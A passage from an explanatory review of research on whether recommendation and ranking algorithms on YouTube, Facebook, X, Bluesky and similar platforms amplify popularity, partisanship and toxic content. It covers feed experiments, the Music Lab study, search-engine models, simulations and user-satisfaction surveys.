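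The researchers repeated the first analysis with popularity (views, likes and comments) in place of partisanship and found no consistent effect in either direction. This is the study's most direct evidence on the Matthew effect, and it suggests that following YouTube's recommendations did not reliably lead users to more popular videos than they would have watched anyway.

However, subtracting the bot's viewing from the person's does not remove all of the recommender's influence, because the person was also choosing from YouTube's recommendations. If she always picked the most partisan of 30 suggestions, the method would attribute the difference to her preferences, even if she would never have found those videos without the list. Bots also can't develop a taste for what they watch. The experiment therefore shows that YouTube's suggestions were milder than the choices of its most partisan users,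 but not what those users would have watched on a site without recommendations.

### Turning off the ranking

Changing real people's feeds avoids some of these problems. During the 2020 U.S. election, Meta let academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram and gave up the right to censor their findings. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, and left others with the usual ranking. The experiment included about 23,000 Facebook and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

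The change had a large effect on what people saw and how long they stayed. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that participants with the usual ranking spent 73% more time on the platform than the average American user, compared with 37% more for those with a chronological feed. The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time than the group with the usual ranking. On Facebook, the chronological group also saw 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources but 43% fewer uncivil posts.

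Yet after three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, in how far apart people were on the issues, or in affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. It had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance.

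Facebook's ranking was unusual at the time, though. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed around the election, many of whose effects and dates remain unknown. In separate Facebook data, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. The ordinary ranking may therefore protect people from misinformation much less than the experiment suggested. The findings on attitudes are less affected, although they also come from a comparison with an unusual feed.

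The experiment also changed the feeds of individual users while everyone else kept the usual ranking. Publishers still had the same reasons to write posts that would do well in that ranking, and the chronological group chose from those posts. A popularity loop depends on the clicks of millions of people, so switching it off for a few thousand of them would leave it almost intact.

### When the ranking has already shaped the choices

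The sceptics' studies mostly treat subscriptions, follows and past viewing as signs of what people want. But suppose recommendations lead ten people to subscribe to a channel in one year, and the next year each of them goes straight to the channel and watches 50 of its videos. A study of the second year would find 500 views from subscribers and none from recommendations, although there might have been no views without the recommendations.

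Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users of X to its ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Beforehand, 76% had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the ranking on as well as off.

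The table's effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely participants' scores vary. Every effect in the middle column is statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column is.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
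| All questions on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Following conservative political activists | +0.18 | −0.01 |

X's ranking raised the share of conservative posts and posts by political activists, and lowered the share of posts by news organizations. Among people who started with a chronological feed, 11.7% of those switched to the ranked feed followed a conservative account at the end of the study, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological one. Another audit, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, found that the ranking also amplified hostility toward political opponents.

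Those new follows also affected the chronological feed, which shows posts from accounts the user follows. After seven weeks with the ranking, people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turned the ranking off would still see its effects. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this helps explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on attitudes, since most Facebook users had probably chosen whom to follow while using a ranked feed.

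However, the evidence for lasting effects comes from two different groups, because nobody in the study had the ranking switched on and then off again. People who were new to the ranking followed more conservative activists, and long-time users who gave it up kept following much the same accounts. The groups may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, since people had to choose the chronological feed. The effects on attitudes were modest and appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, and neither party loyalty nor affective polarization changed.

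Affective polarization can respond to ranking, though. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to move posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 campaign. Affective polarization shifted within ten days. Turning a ranking off changes many things at once, and their effects may partly cancel out. On Facebook, for instance, the chronological feed had more political content but less incivility.

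### How much of the sceptical case survives

The sceptical case is strongest for search. Someone who types a specific query supplies information that did not come from the ranker, which gives obscure pages a chance against famous ones. Sceptics are also right that, after 2019, YouTube rarely sent people to extremist channels unless they had already shown an interest in such content.

The claim that people would have made the same choices anyway is weaker. Random assignment shows that some of the new follows on X would not have happened without the ranking. The follows were voluntary, and sceptics can fairly say that the ranking helped people find accounts they liked. But follows and subscriptions are partly a result of past rankings, so studies that treat them as independent demand will underestimate the effect of rankings.

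Most of these experiments also measured political attitudes, which tell us little about whether the best items reached the top. If items A and B in the two-slot example were both recipes, the page would get six fewer clicks per 100 visitors with the worse one first, but nobody's political attitudes would change. To find out whether B would have ranked first if both had started equal, researchers have to vary which items get the early lead.

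## Does early popularity or quality decide what rises?

Sceptics expect good items to rise wherever they start, whereas people who worry about feedback loops expect an early lead to last. Sales figures cannot settle this, because every book or song has only one history. In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) give the example of the first Harry Potter book, which eight publishers rejected before it sold millions of copies. A fan could say that the publishers misjudged what readers wanted. Finding out how much luck was involved would require rerunning history several times from the day the book came out. If the book succeeded every time, its quality would be the likely reason.

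### Eight histories for the same songs

Researchers can test whether early popularity or quality decides what rises by starting several small markets with the same goods and seeing whether the same ones win in each. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked.

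Visitors were randomly assigned to groups. About a fifth were in an independent group and saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were in one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so any large differences between worlds had to come from who happened to arrive early and what they picked.

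The team ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people per world. In the first run, each visitor saw the songs in a random order. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw them sorted from most to least downloaded, as a simple ranking system would sort them.

| In the eight worlds | Random order | Sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening to the most downloaded song | About 20% | Almost 50% |
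| Chance of listening to a middling song | About 7% | About 5% |
| Gini coefficient of downloads | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 if all the songs have the same number of downloads to close to 1 if one song has nearly all of them. All eight worlds were more unequal than the independent group, whose coefficient in the second run was 0.19. Every sorted world was more unequal than every unsorted one. Salganik and Watts compare the average difference between the two runs to the difference in income inequality between countries like France and countries like Peru.

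Inequality alone does not show that luck mattered, since everyone might have converged on the best songs. To measure luck, the team compared each song's share of downloads in every pair of worlds and averaged the differences. A song with 10%, 4% and 1% of the downloads in three worlds would differ by 6, 9 and 3 percentage points, an average of 6. In both runs, download shares varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. The worlds differed by about 50% more when the songs were sorted, but this increase fell just short of statistical significance.

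Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group, where nobody could copy anyone else. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Downloads were a fair guide to what people enjoyed, so a bad proxy doesn't explain the odd results. The researchers found a correlation of 0.87 between a song's average rating and the chance that a listener would download it.

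The sceptics have some support here. When Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over the eight worlds, the averages from the two runs had a correlation of 0.93. Over many histories, then, mostly the same songs would come out ahead. But a real song gets only one history, and its rank in any single world could be far from its average.

The experiment doesn't show as clearly how much of this came from ranking. In the second run, people saw both a sorted list and download counts, so they may have chosen the top song because it was on top or because others had downloaded it. A feed that doesn't show counts would have only the first effect. Comparing the two runs helps, but the layout also changed from a grid to a single column, and the share of women rose from 36% to 74%. Salganik and colleagues expected popularity to matter more outside the experiment, where advertising and media attention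 add to it.

A third run, with a sorted list and only two worlds, suggests that the effect might weaken when people listen to more songs. The 2,930 participants were older and more international, and listened to an average of 7.7 songs each, compared with 3.6 in the second run. Downloads were about as unequal as before, but the worlds seemed to differ less from each other. Salganik and Watts suspect that this was because people listened to enough songs to notice the best ones. That is only a plausible guess, because the run had just one pair of worlds to compare.

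Tastes mattered in the third run too, where new participants changed which songs won. Changing the page had mostly affected how much songs won by. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half of six of the eight worlds in the second run, but it came fifth in one of the third run's two worlds and sixth in the other.

### Turning the chart upside down

In those runs, the early leaders were ahead because participants had actually downloaded them more. *Leading the Herd astray* describes a follow-up in which the researchers reversed the songs' apparent popularity, so that the least downloaded songs looked like the most downloaded, and then observed how 12,207 participants responded.

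For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the overall ranking did not stay inverted, partly because the very best songs eventually recovered. This fits the two-slot example, where only a far more appealing item could overtake the one above it. An undeserved lead can keep an average song above a slightly better one for a long time, but it is much less likely to keep it above an outstanding one.

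### How long a good page has to wait

All the songs in Music Lab started on the same day, but a new web page has to compete with pages that have been collecting links for years. Even if quality wins in the end, it may take a long time. Cho and Roy (2004) tried to estimate how long that takes in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*.

Cho and Roy first copied 154 websites twice, seven months apart. The 20% of pages that started with the most links gained more than 70% of the new links, and the bottom 60% gained almost none. Search engines may have caused some of this, but the popular pages may also have been better. Nobody could test this by stopping people from using search engines, so Cho and Roy turned to a model.

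In the model, *P* is the share of web users who already like a page, and *Q* is the chance that someone who visits it will like it. The page's popularity grows at the rate

c × Pᵏ × (Q − P)

where *c* is a constant. The last term shrinks as the page runs out of new people to please. If people only follow links at random, visits are proportional to popularity and *k* is 1. If they only use a search engine that lists popular pages first, Cho and Roy estimate that *k* is 9/4. A page that 90% of users like then gets 140 times as many visits as one that 10% like, instead of nine times as many.

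They applied this to a page that every visitor likes but that only one user in 100 million has visited at first. The page became popular with nearly everyone in less than 25 units of time with random surfing, but took 1,650 units, or 66 times as long, with the search engine. It stayed obscure for almost all of that longer period and then became popular very quickly.

The factor of 66 depends heavily on where the page starts. With the search engine, the equation implies that the wait is roughly proportional to

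1 / (Q × P₀^1.25)

where *P₀* is the page's initial popularity. Doubling the page's quality halves the wait, but giving it ten times as many early fans cuts the wait from 1,650 units to about 93. A head start can therefore make up for a large difference in quality. The table compares the original page with a much worse one that starts with ten times the following, and shows how long each takes to reach half its eventual popularity.

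| | Better page | Worse page |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a visitor likes it | 100% | 10% |
| Users who like it at the start | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Time needed with random surfing | 18 | 138 |
| Time needed with the search engine | 1,650 | 930 |

With random surfing, the better page wins easily. With the search engine, the worse page takes off first.

Cho and Roy assume that everyone relies on one search engine, which always lists the same pages in order of popularity. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic for search in general, although it could describe repeated searches for a single topic. Fortunato and colleagues found that real traffic did not follow this pattern, so the estimate of 66 is a poor guide to the web as a whole. It applies better to a site that shows everyone the same chart, and it helps explain why later researchers tried promoting new pages at random.

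### When choices do not reveal quality

Few large companies sort by popularity alone, so a cleverer ranker might avoid these problems by estimating quality separately. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2023) examine this possibility in *Ranking with Popularity Bias*. In their model, three numbers add up to a person's inclination to choose an item:

x = quality + popularity + position

If the page shows only one item, the person chooses it with probability eˣ / (1 + eˣ). The popularity term rises each time someone chooses the item, until it reaches a ceiling.

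If position adds nothing, an item with a quality of 0.2 and a popularity term of 0.8 has an *x* of 1, so 73% of people choose it. A worse item, with a quality of −0.2 and a popularity term of 1.2, also has an *x* of 1. Once both popularity terms have reached their ceilings, people will choose the two items equally often, no matter how much data the site collects. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that, because of cases like this, for every ranking method there is some situation where more data never eliminates its mistakes, and its total expected loss to users grows in proportion to the number of users it serves.

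The problem becomes solvable if users vary enough to separate the effect of quality from that of popularity. For this case, the paper gives a ranking method that deliberately tries uncertain items. Its total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of users, so with 100 times as many users, the total loss is about ten times as large and the loss per user is about 90% lower. The method also requires the effect of position to be known in advance.

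The team also simulated a ranker that sorted items only by past selections. Depending on luck, either high-quality or low-quality items reached the top and stayed there. The simulated users preferred better items, as the Music Lab participants did, but this preference did not always undo a bad start.

Early popularity is also less worrying for two reasons. People may enjoy a popular film partly because they can discuss it with friends, so popularity can add to its value. Early success can also improve a creator's later work, because an audience brings more money and practice. Tennenholtz and colleagues note that this could make users better off in the long run, although creators who never find an audience may give up. In such a market, the winning item may be the best by the end, even if it was no better than its rivals at the start.

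### Simulating years of retraining

Researchers outside the companies that run recommenders can rarely experiment on live systems, so most of what they know about the long-term effects of retraining comes from simulations.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) ran an influential early simulation in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They gave each of 100 simulated users fixed tastes and added ten new items at every step. Users chose items based on both their tastes and the order of the recommendations. When the researchers trained a recommender only once, similar users at first consumed more of the same items than they would have under ideal recommendations, but the effect soon faded. When they retrained it at every step, the excess similarity kept growing without a matching gain in how much users valued what they consumed.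 The users who lost the most value also tended to become the most like their nearest neighbor.

Two of the algorithms made users alike to about the same degree, but the one that inferred tastes from patterns in past choices made consumption more unequal across items than the one that matched items to users by their attributes. In a preliminary test, weighting the data to account for past recommendations made users better off and less alike. However, the simulated users already knew, on average, 98% of what each item was worth to them, so a recommender could save them effort by putting good items near the top but could tell them little that was new.

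In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated 20 rounds of recommendations with three algorithms, starting from about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. In each round, simulated users picked films from their lists, and the next round's algorithm learned from those picks. The average popularity of the recommended films rose under all three algorithms, and the share of the catalog recommended to anyone fell. The recorded tastes of women, who had provided about a quarter of the ratings, drifted further from the originals than men's did.

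The paper also offers a short proof that popularity must keep rising, but the proof assumes that recommendations are always more popular than the data behind them. The simulated users had no way to find films themselves, so the results show what could happen if people followed only recommendations, but not how much the effect shrinks when people also find films in other ways.

Barlacchi and colleagues tested this in their February 2026 paper, using Amazon purchases by 1,021 people and listening records from 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They trained eight algorithms on the first months of real data, then simulated two more years, retraining each algorithm every month. They also varied how often people followed recommendations, using five levels from never to always. A person who followed a recommendation chose from a list of 20 items and was more likely to pick the higher-scoring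 ones. Otherwise, the person chose from a mixture of currently popular items (40%), items they had bought or played before (40%) and random unfamiliar ones (20%).

In retail, relying more on recommendations generally made sales more concentrated. The SpectralCF algorithm had the largest effect. After two years, the Gini coefficient of sales was 0.71 if shoppers never followed its recommendations and 0.95 if they always did. Raising the share of choices that followed recommendations from 20% to 80% increased purchases of coffee, the most popular item, by 36% and reduced purchases of electrical outlets by 86%.

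Concentration rose most sharply under SpectralCF, DCN-V2 and BPR, the three algorithms that had recommended the smallest share of the available items in the initial test on Amazon data.

| Algorithm | Share of items recommended | Accuracy score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| SpectralCF | 1.7% | 0.20 |
| DCN-V2 | 4.1% | 0.17 |
| BPR | 7.5% | 0.25 |
| NGCF | 39.0% | 0.23 |
| NeuMF | 40.5% | 0.30 |
| DeepFM | 56.1% | 0.11 |
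| ItemKNN | 60.6% | 0.12 |
| SGL | 70.5% | 0.36 |

SpectralCF recommended only about 25 of the 1,448 items, so it is unsurprising that sales became concentrated. The most accurate algorithm, SGL, also recommended the widest range of items, which suggests that a retailer can broaden its recommendations without giving up accuracy.

In music, every algorithm had a mild effect on concentration, even though DCN-V2 recommended only 7% of the artists. The most popular music gained almost no new listeners, and most of its extra plays came from people who already listened to it. ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a person has already chosen, brought new listeners to obscure music. A Matthew effect therefore seems to depend on both the algorithm and the market, and an estimate from one shop may not hold for a streaming service.

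An earlier version of the study, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), used only retail data and reported that the feedback loop broadened what each person bought, mainly among medium and heavy buyers. But the 2026 paper followed people over time and found that individual variety fell under every algorithm in both markets. The two findings are compatible. If variety falls from 70 to 60 among people who rely heavily on recommendations and from 60 to 50 among those who don't, the first group still has more variety than the second.

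Recommendations may not have caused that decline, however. Variety fell in a similar way no matter how often people followed recommendations, even when they never did. Some of the decline was probably built into the simulation, because people choosing for themselves drew many of their options from their own past choices.

Concentration across the whole market also grew, but the growth slowed and seemed to be leveling off by the end of the two years. This is evidence against the idea that a few items must eventually take everything. But a market can be stable and still very unequal, so the leveling off doesn't help sellers whose products end up near the bottom.

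These figures can't show whether the best items won, because the simulation has no independent measure of quality. A Gini coefficient of 0.95 could mean that everyone had settled on the best products or on mediocre ones. The items also seem to have been broad types of product, such as coffee, and in music they were artists. A simulation at that level can't show whether an early lead helps one brand of coffee beat a better one.

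### What an ordinary A/B test misses

Companies usually evaluate changes with A/B tests, which give one version of a product to some randomly chosen users and another to the rest. These experiments have produced mixed results on variety. In their review, Barlacchi and colleagues list Lee and Hosanagar's field experiment on sales diversity (2018) among studies in which recommenders led individuals to explore more but concentrated total demand. They list an experiment on Spotify by Holtz and colleagues (2020) among studies in which recommendations made people's listening less diverse. In the simulation, music listeners ended up with more variety the more they relied on recommendations. The mismatch with the Spotify result is a reason not to rely too heavily on the simulation.

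A/B tests are good at measuring how a ranking affects the people who see it but, like the Facebook feed experiment, they can miss how it affects the market. In the two-slot example, A gets 40 clicks and B gets 12 when A is first, while A gets 10 and B gets 48 when B is first. Suppose the site sorts by each day's clicks, and engineers test a new ranker that puts B first for some visitors. Clicks from both groups go into the same log.

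| Visitors who see B first | Clicks on A per 100 visitors | Clicks on B per 100 visitors | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.7 | 12.4 | A |
| 10% | 37.0 | 15.6 | A |
| 40% | 28.0 | 26.4 | A |
| 45% | 26.5 | 28.2 | B |
| 100% | 10.0 | 48.0 | B |

A test on 1% of visitors would correctly show that people who see B first click more. But it would wrongly suggest that the new ranker has no effect on which item is popular, because A would still lead by a wide margin. If more than about 42% of visitors saw B first for one day, B would take the lead and keep it after the test ended. Running the 1% test for longer would not reveal this.

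The shared log also biases the comparison between the groups. If the new ranker helps people discover a song, their clicks can raise that song in the old ranker as well. The two groups then look more alike, and the test underestimates the effect of the change. The test can overestimate the effect if the groups compete for something scarce. When a recommender leads one group to book the last rooms in a hotel, the other group has to book elsewhere, so part of the measured difference comes from bookings that shifted from one group to the other.

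Even switching the ranking for everyone would not solve the problem Salganik and colleagues started with, because it would produce only one new history. If a song then rose to the top, nobody could tell whether it would do so again.

A better experiment would bring Music Lab's design to a working platform. The company would divide its users into perhaps 20 groups and give each a separate log and a ranker trained only on that log. It would briefly boost a random selection of new items in each group, so that the same item would start with an advantage in some groups but not others. Another group would see items in random order, to measure their appeal independently of past rankings. The company would also ask some users whether they were glad to have seen what they were shown.

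After a year of regular retraining, it would compare each item's success with and without the boost. If the same items led in nearly every group, with or without a boost, the sceptics would be right about that platform. If boosted items were still well ahead of equally appealing items that got no boost, early popularity would explain much of their lead. The number of groups would matter more than the number of users, because each group shows only one way the rankings could develop.

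In this design, each ranker would learn from a twentieth of the usual data, so early luck would matter more than it does on the full platform. The company could check this by making some groups much larger than others. The groups would also influence each other, because friends in different groups would send each other links and musicians would respond to their total audience. Music Lab had a smaller version of this problem, and its researchers excluded data from participants who might have learned what was popular in another world. Separating users by country would reduce this influence but make it harder to tell differences in luck from differences in taste.

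Access to live platforms is the larger obstacle. Mansoury and colleagues wrote that testing on one would have been ideal, but that they ran a simulation because they didn't have one.

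## Do people value what they click on?

In the Music Lab experiment, people mostly downloaded the songs they rated highly, so downloads were a good guide to what they enjoyed. But they heard each song before deciding whether to download it. Social networks learn from much quicker reactions, including reactions to posts that annoy people. To find out how well those reactions match satisfaction, researchers have asked users about particular posts a ranking picked for them.

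### Ratings of individual tweets

The most direct measurements come from *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025). In February 2023, they recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter (now X) at least a few times a week. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and covered the page so that nobody could read them in advance. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. On average, two or three tweets appeared in both sets.

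Participants then went through all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one on Twitter. Milli and colleagues counted "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. The average rating was close to 0.5 for both timelines, so people wanted much of what they saw. Tweets from the ranked timeline scored 0.023 points higher overall than those from the chronological one, but 0.065 points lower among political tweets.

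The researchers express these differences in standard deviations of users' average ratings of their chronological timelines. One standard deviation is about 0.36 points, and dividing by it gives a difference of 0.06 standard deviations for all tweets and −0.18 for political ones. If users' averages follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.06 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile, and a fall of 0.18 would move them to about the 43rd.

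| Effect of Twitter's ranking, in standard deviations | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 | No clear change |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's own randomized tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline. The ratings suggest that the ranked tweets were hardly more welcome than their contacts' latest tweets. Changing only about two ratings in every 100 from "indifferent" to "yes" would produce a gain of 0.023 points.

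Users disliked the political tweets the ranking selected, which were angrier and more partisan, rather than political tweets in general. Political tweets in the chronological timeline scored 0.52, about the same as chronological tweets overall. Across all tweets, 11.6% of those in the ranked timeline expressed hostility toward the other political side, compared with 8.5% in the chronological one. This hostility may explain the lower ratings, but the study did not test that separately.

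The participants were younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users overall. They also rated tweets one by one in a survey, whereas people normally scroll past many of them. Gauthier and colleagues showed that a chronological timeline on X still reflects earlier rankings. If earlier rankings had already filled both timelines with similar accounts, the comparison would underestimate the effect of ranking by engagement.

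### Building a timeline from the ratings

Milli and colleagues also took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and made a new timeline from the ten rated highest. Compared with Twitter's selection, these tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile, and they left readers happier.

But the new timeline was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It was less hostile mainly because fewer tweets attacked the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A Democrat, for example, would see fewer tweets from Republicans but about as many from Democrats attacking Republicans. The new timeline did not significantly change how the tweets made readers feel about either side.

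This side effect may be avoidable. With only three possible ratings, many tweets tied, and the researchers at first broke the ties at random. When they broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility toward the other side, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more tweets from their own side. The pool of tweets was also very small, and Twitter's ranking had chosen about half of it. With thousands of tweets, a platform might find more civil posts by political opponents that people would be glad to read.

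### Replies to posts people dislike

People may reply to a post because they like it or because it infuriates them. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that angry replies pull X's ranking away from what people care about.

The study used a standard psychological list of 19 basic values, such as caring for others, tradition and following rules. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X described their own values and installed a browser extension that recorded both their "For You" feeds and posts from the accounts they followed. A language model trained on human judgments estimated which values each post expressed. The researchers then calculated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in "For You".

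For each user, the researchers put the 19 values in order of importance to that user and compared this with how strongly the posts of followed accounts, or the ranking, favored each value. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were identical, 0 that they were unrelated, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other. Users' own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with what followed accounts' posts favored and −0.15 with what the ranking favored. Roughly, for any two values, followed accounts' posts favored the one the user cared about more 60% of the time, and the ranking did so 45% of the time.

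The ranking tended to promote posts that expressed tradition, rule-following and concern for the security of society, and to demote posts about caring, dependability and protecting nature. The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans.

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
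| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Likes and reposts therefore matched people's values fairly well, but replies did not. In *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, says users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the paper's figures for likes and reposts suggest the opposite.

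Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If every reply had a weight of 27 and every other action counted as a like with a weight of 1, replies would contribute about 184 points per 100 actions and everything else about 93. Replies would then supply about two-thirds of the score.

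Epstein and colleagues propose a feedback loop. When someone replies angrily to a post, the software predicts that she will probably reply to similar posts, and the high weight on replies moves those posts up her feed. She then has more of them to reply to. The loop could affect Democrats more if they see more posts that they want to argue with. The posts that got the most engagement across X were closer to Republicans' values than to Democrats'.

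The evidence for the loop is much weaker than the evidence for the mismatch. The data on people's own engagement cover 961 actions by 149 people, which would include only about 65 replies. The study was also observational, so it cannot show that replying caused the feeds to change. A second round of data collection again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20), but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04).

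Even a clear mismatch of values would not prove that people were dissatisfied. Someone who cares about protecting nature may be glad to see a post by a politician who wants to allow more drilling, because it keeps them informed. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Ziv Epstein speculated that many people do want to see a range of views.

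Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the ranking no longer favors replies in this way. According to 404 Media, he acknowledged that the software's reply predictions had been the largest source of "ragebait" (posts that provoke anger), and that the company knew people who replied angrily were then shown more of it. X had since multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 when the post came from a friend, and Bier said this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The 2024 data cannot confirm that improvement. But his account supports the researchers' explanation and suggests that a reply to a friend is better evidence of interest than a reply to a stranger.

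### What happens when toxic posts disappear

Experiments can show more directly whether unpleasant posts attract engagement. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues persuaded 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to install a browser extension. For six weeks in 2022, it hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group of them. Text counted as toxic if software predicted that at least three in ten people would call it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

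This removed 7% of the posts, comments and replies that the group would have seen. An index of engagement, which combined time, reactions, posts, ad clicks and other behavior, fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or about 9%. People made up for it by spending 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly other social networks such as Reddit. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X, participants whose feeds contained less political hostility also spent slightly less time there and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder.

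People used the sites less when toxic posts were hidden, so if behavior shows what people value, hiding the posts might have made them worse off. To test this, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which 4,120 people read posts of varying toxicity. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing by doing so. The researchers then asked how much money participants would want for reading similar posts later, since asking for more suggests a less pleasant experience.

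The answers depended on the kind of toxicity. People seemed to want more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, although the evidence was only suggestive. Profanity made no clear difference to how much money they wanted, and they found the profane post more entertaining than a milder version. People could therefore click on the comments both for posts they enjoyed and for posts they would rather have avoided. Rafael Jiménez-Durán, one of the researchers, warned in ProMarket in July 2025 against using changes in engagement as a stand-in for changes in welfare. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised the paper in May 2026, and the new abstract still reports the findings on engagement and curiosity but omits the one on welfare.

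People may not be better off without toxic posts. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts from some of 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Hiding them raised symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by about 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of posts at random had no such effect.

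People in the filtered group also felt lonelier. The harm was greater for those whose feeds contained more posts from peers, as opposed to celebrities and organizations. The researchers suggest that people can learn what their friends are arguing about even from a hostile post. If so, some engagement with toxic posts reflects a real benefit, even if people would not say they enjoy them. This was one fairly small experiment with a surprising result, so it needs repeating. Still, it is a good reason not to treat every click made in anger as a mistake.

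### Feeds that promote something else

A platform can also change what it promotes. William Brady of Northwestern University and his colleagues built three feeds for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders write their own rankings. They randomly assigned 2,000 users to the feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 U.S. election (Northwestern University, *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*). One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed them in chronological order. The third, called "diversified", gave less room to toxic posts and to people who post constantly, and more to constructive discussion.

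Ranking posts by engagement instead of chronologically increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. But it did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. After the election, people with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-ranked feed.

These results suggest that a feed can contain much less outrage without people enjoying it less. The evidence is weaker for large commercial platforms, because Bluesky's users lean left and the researchers' engagement ranking used far less data than X's or Facebook's would. The finding on enjoyment compares whole feeds, so it does not show which posts people were glad to see.

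In a larger experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their usual rankings or one of five alternatives for up to six months. The alternatives promoted material such as reliable news and posts likely to appeal to both parties. Taken together, they slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, but they did not increase use on every platform. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

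Participants spent more time on X but reported slightly fewer positive experiences with social media, even though the new rankings promoted posts that the researchers expected to be good for people. The measure of experiences covered social media in general, so it cannot show that people enjoyed X itself less.

### Quick reactions and considered choices

One explanation for the gap is that people react to posts before thinking about them, much like the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' theory. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested whether hurried choices also make a ranking more biased.

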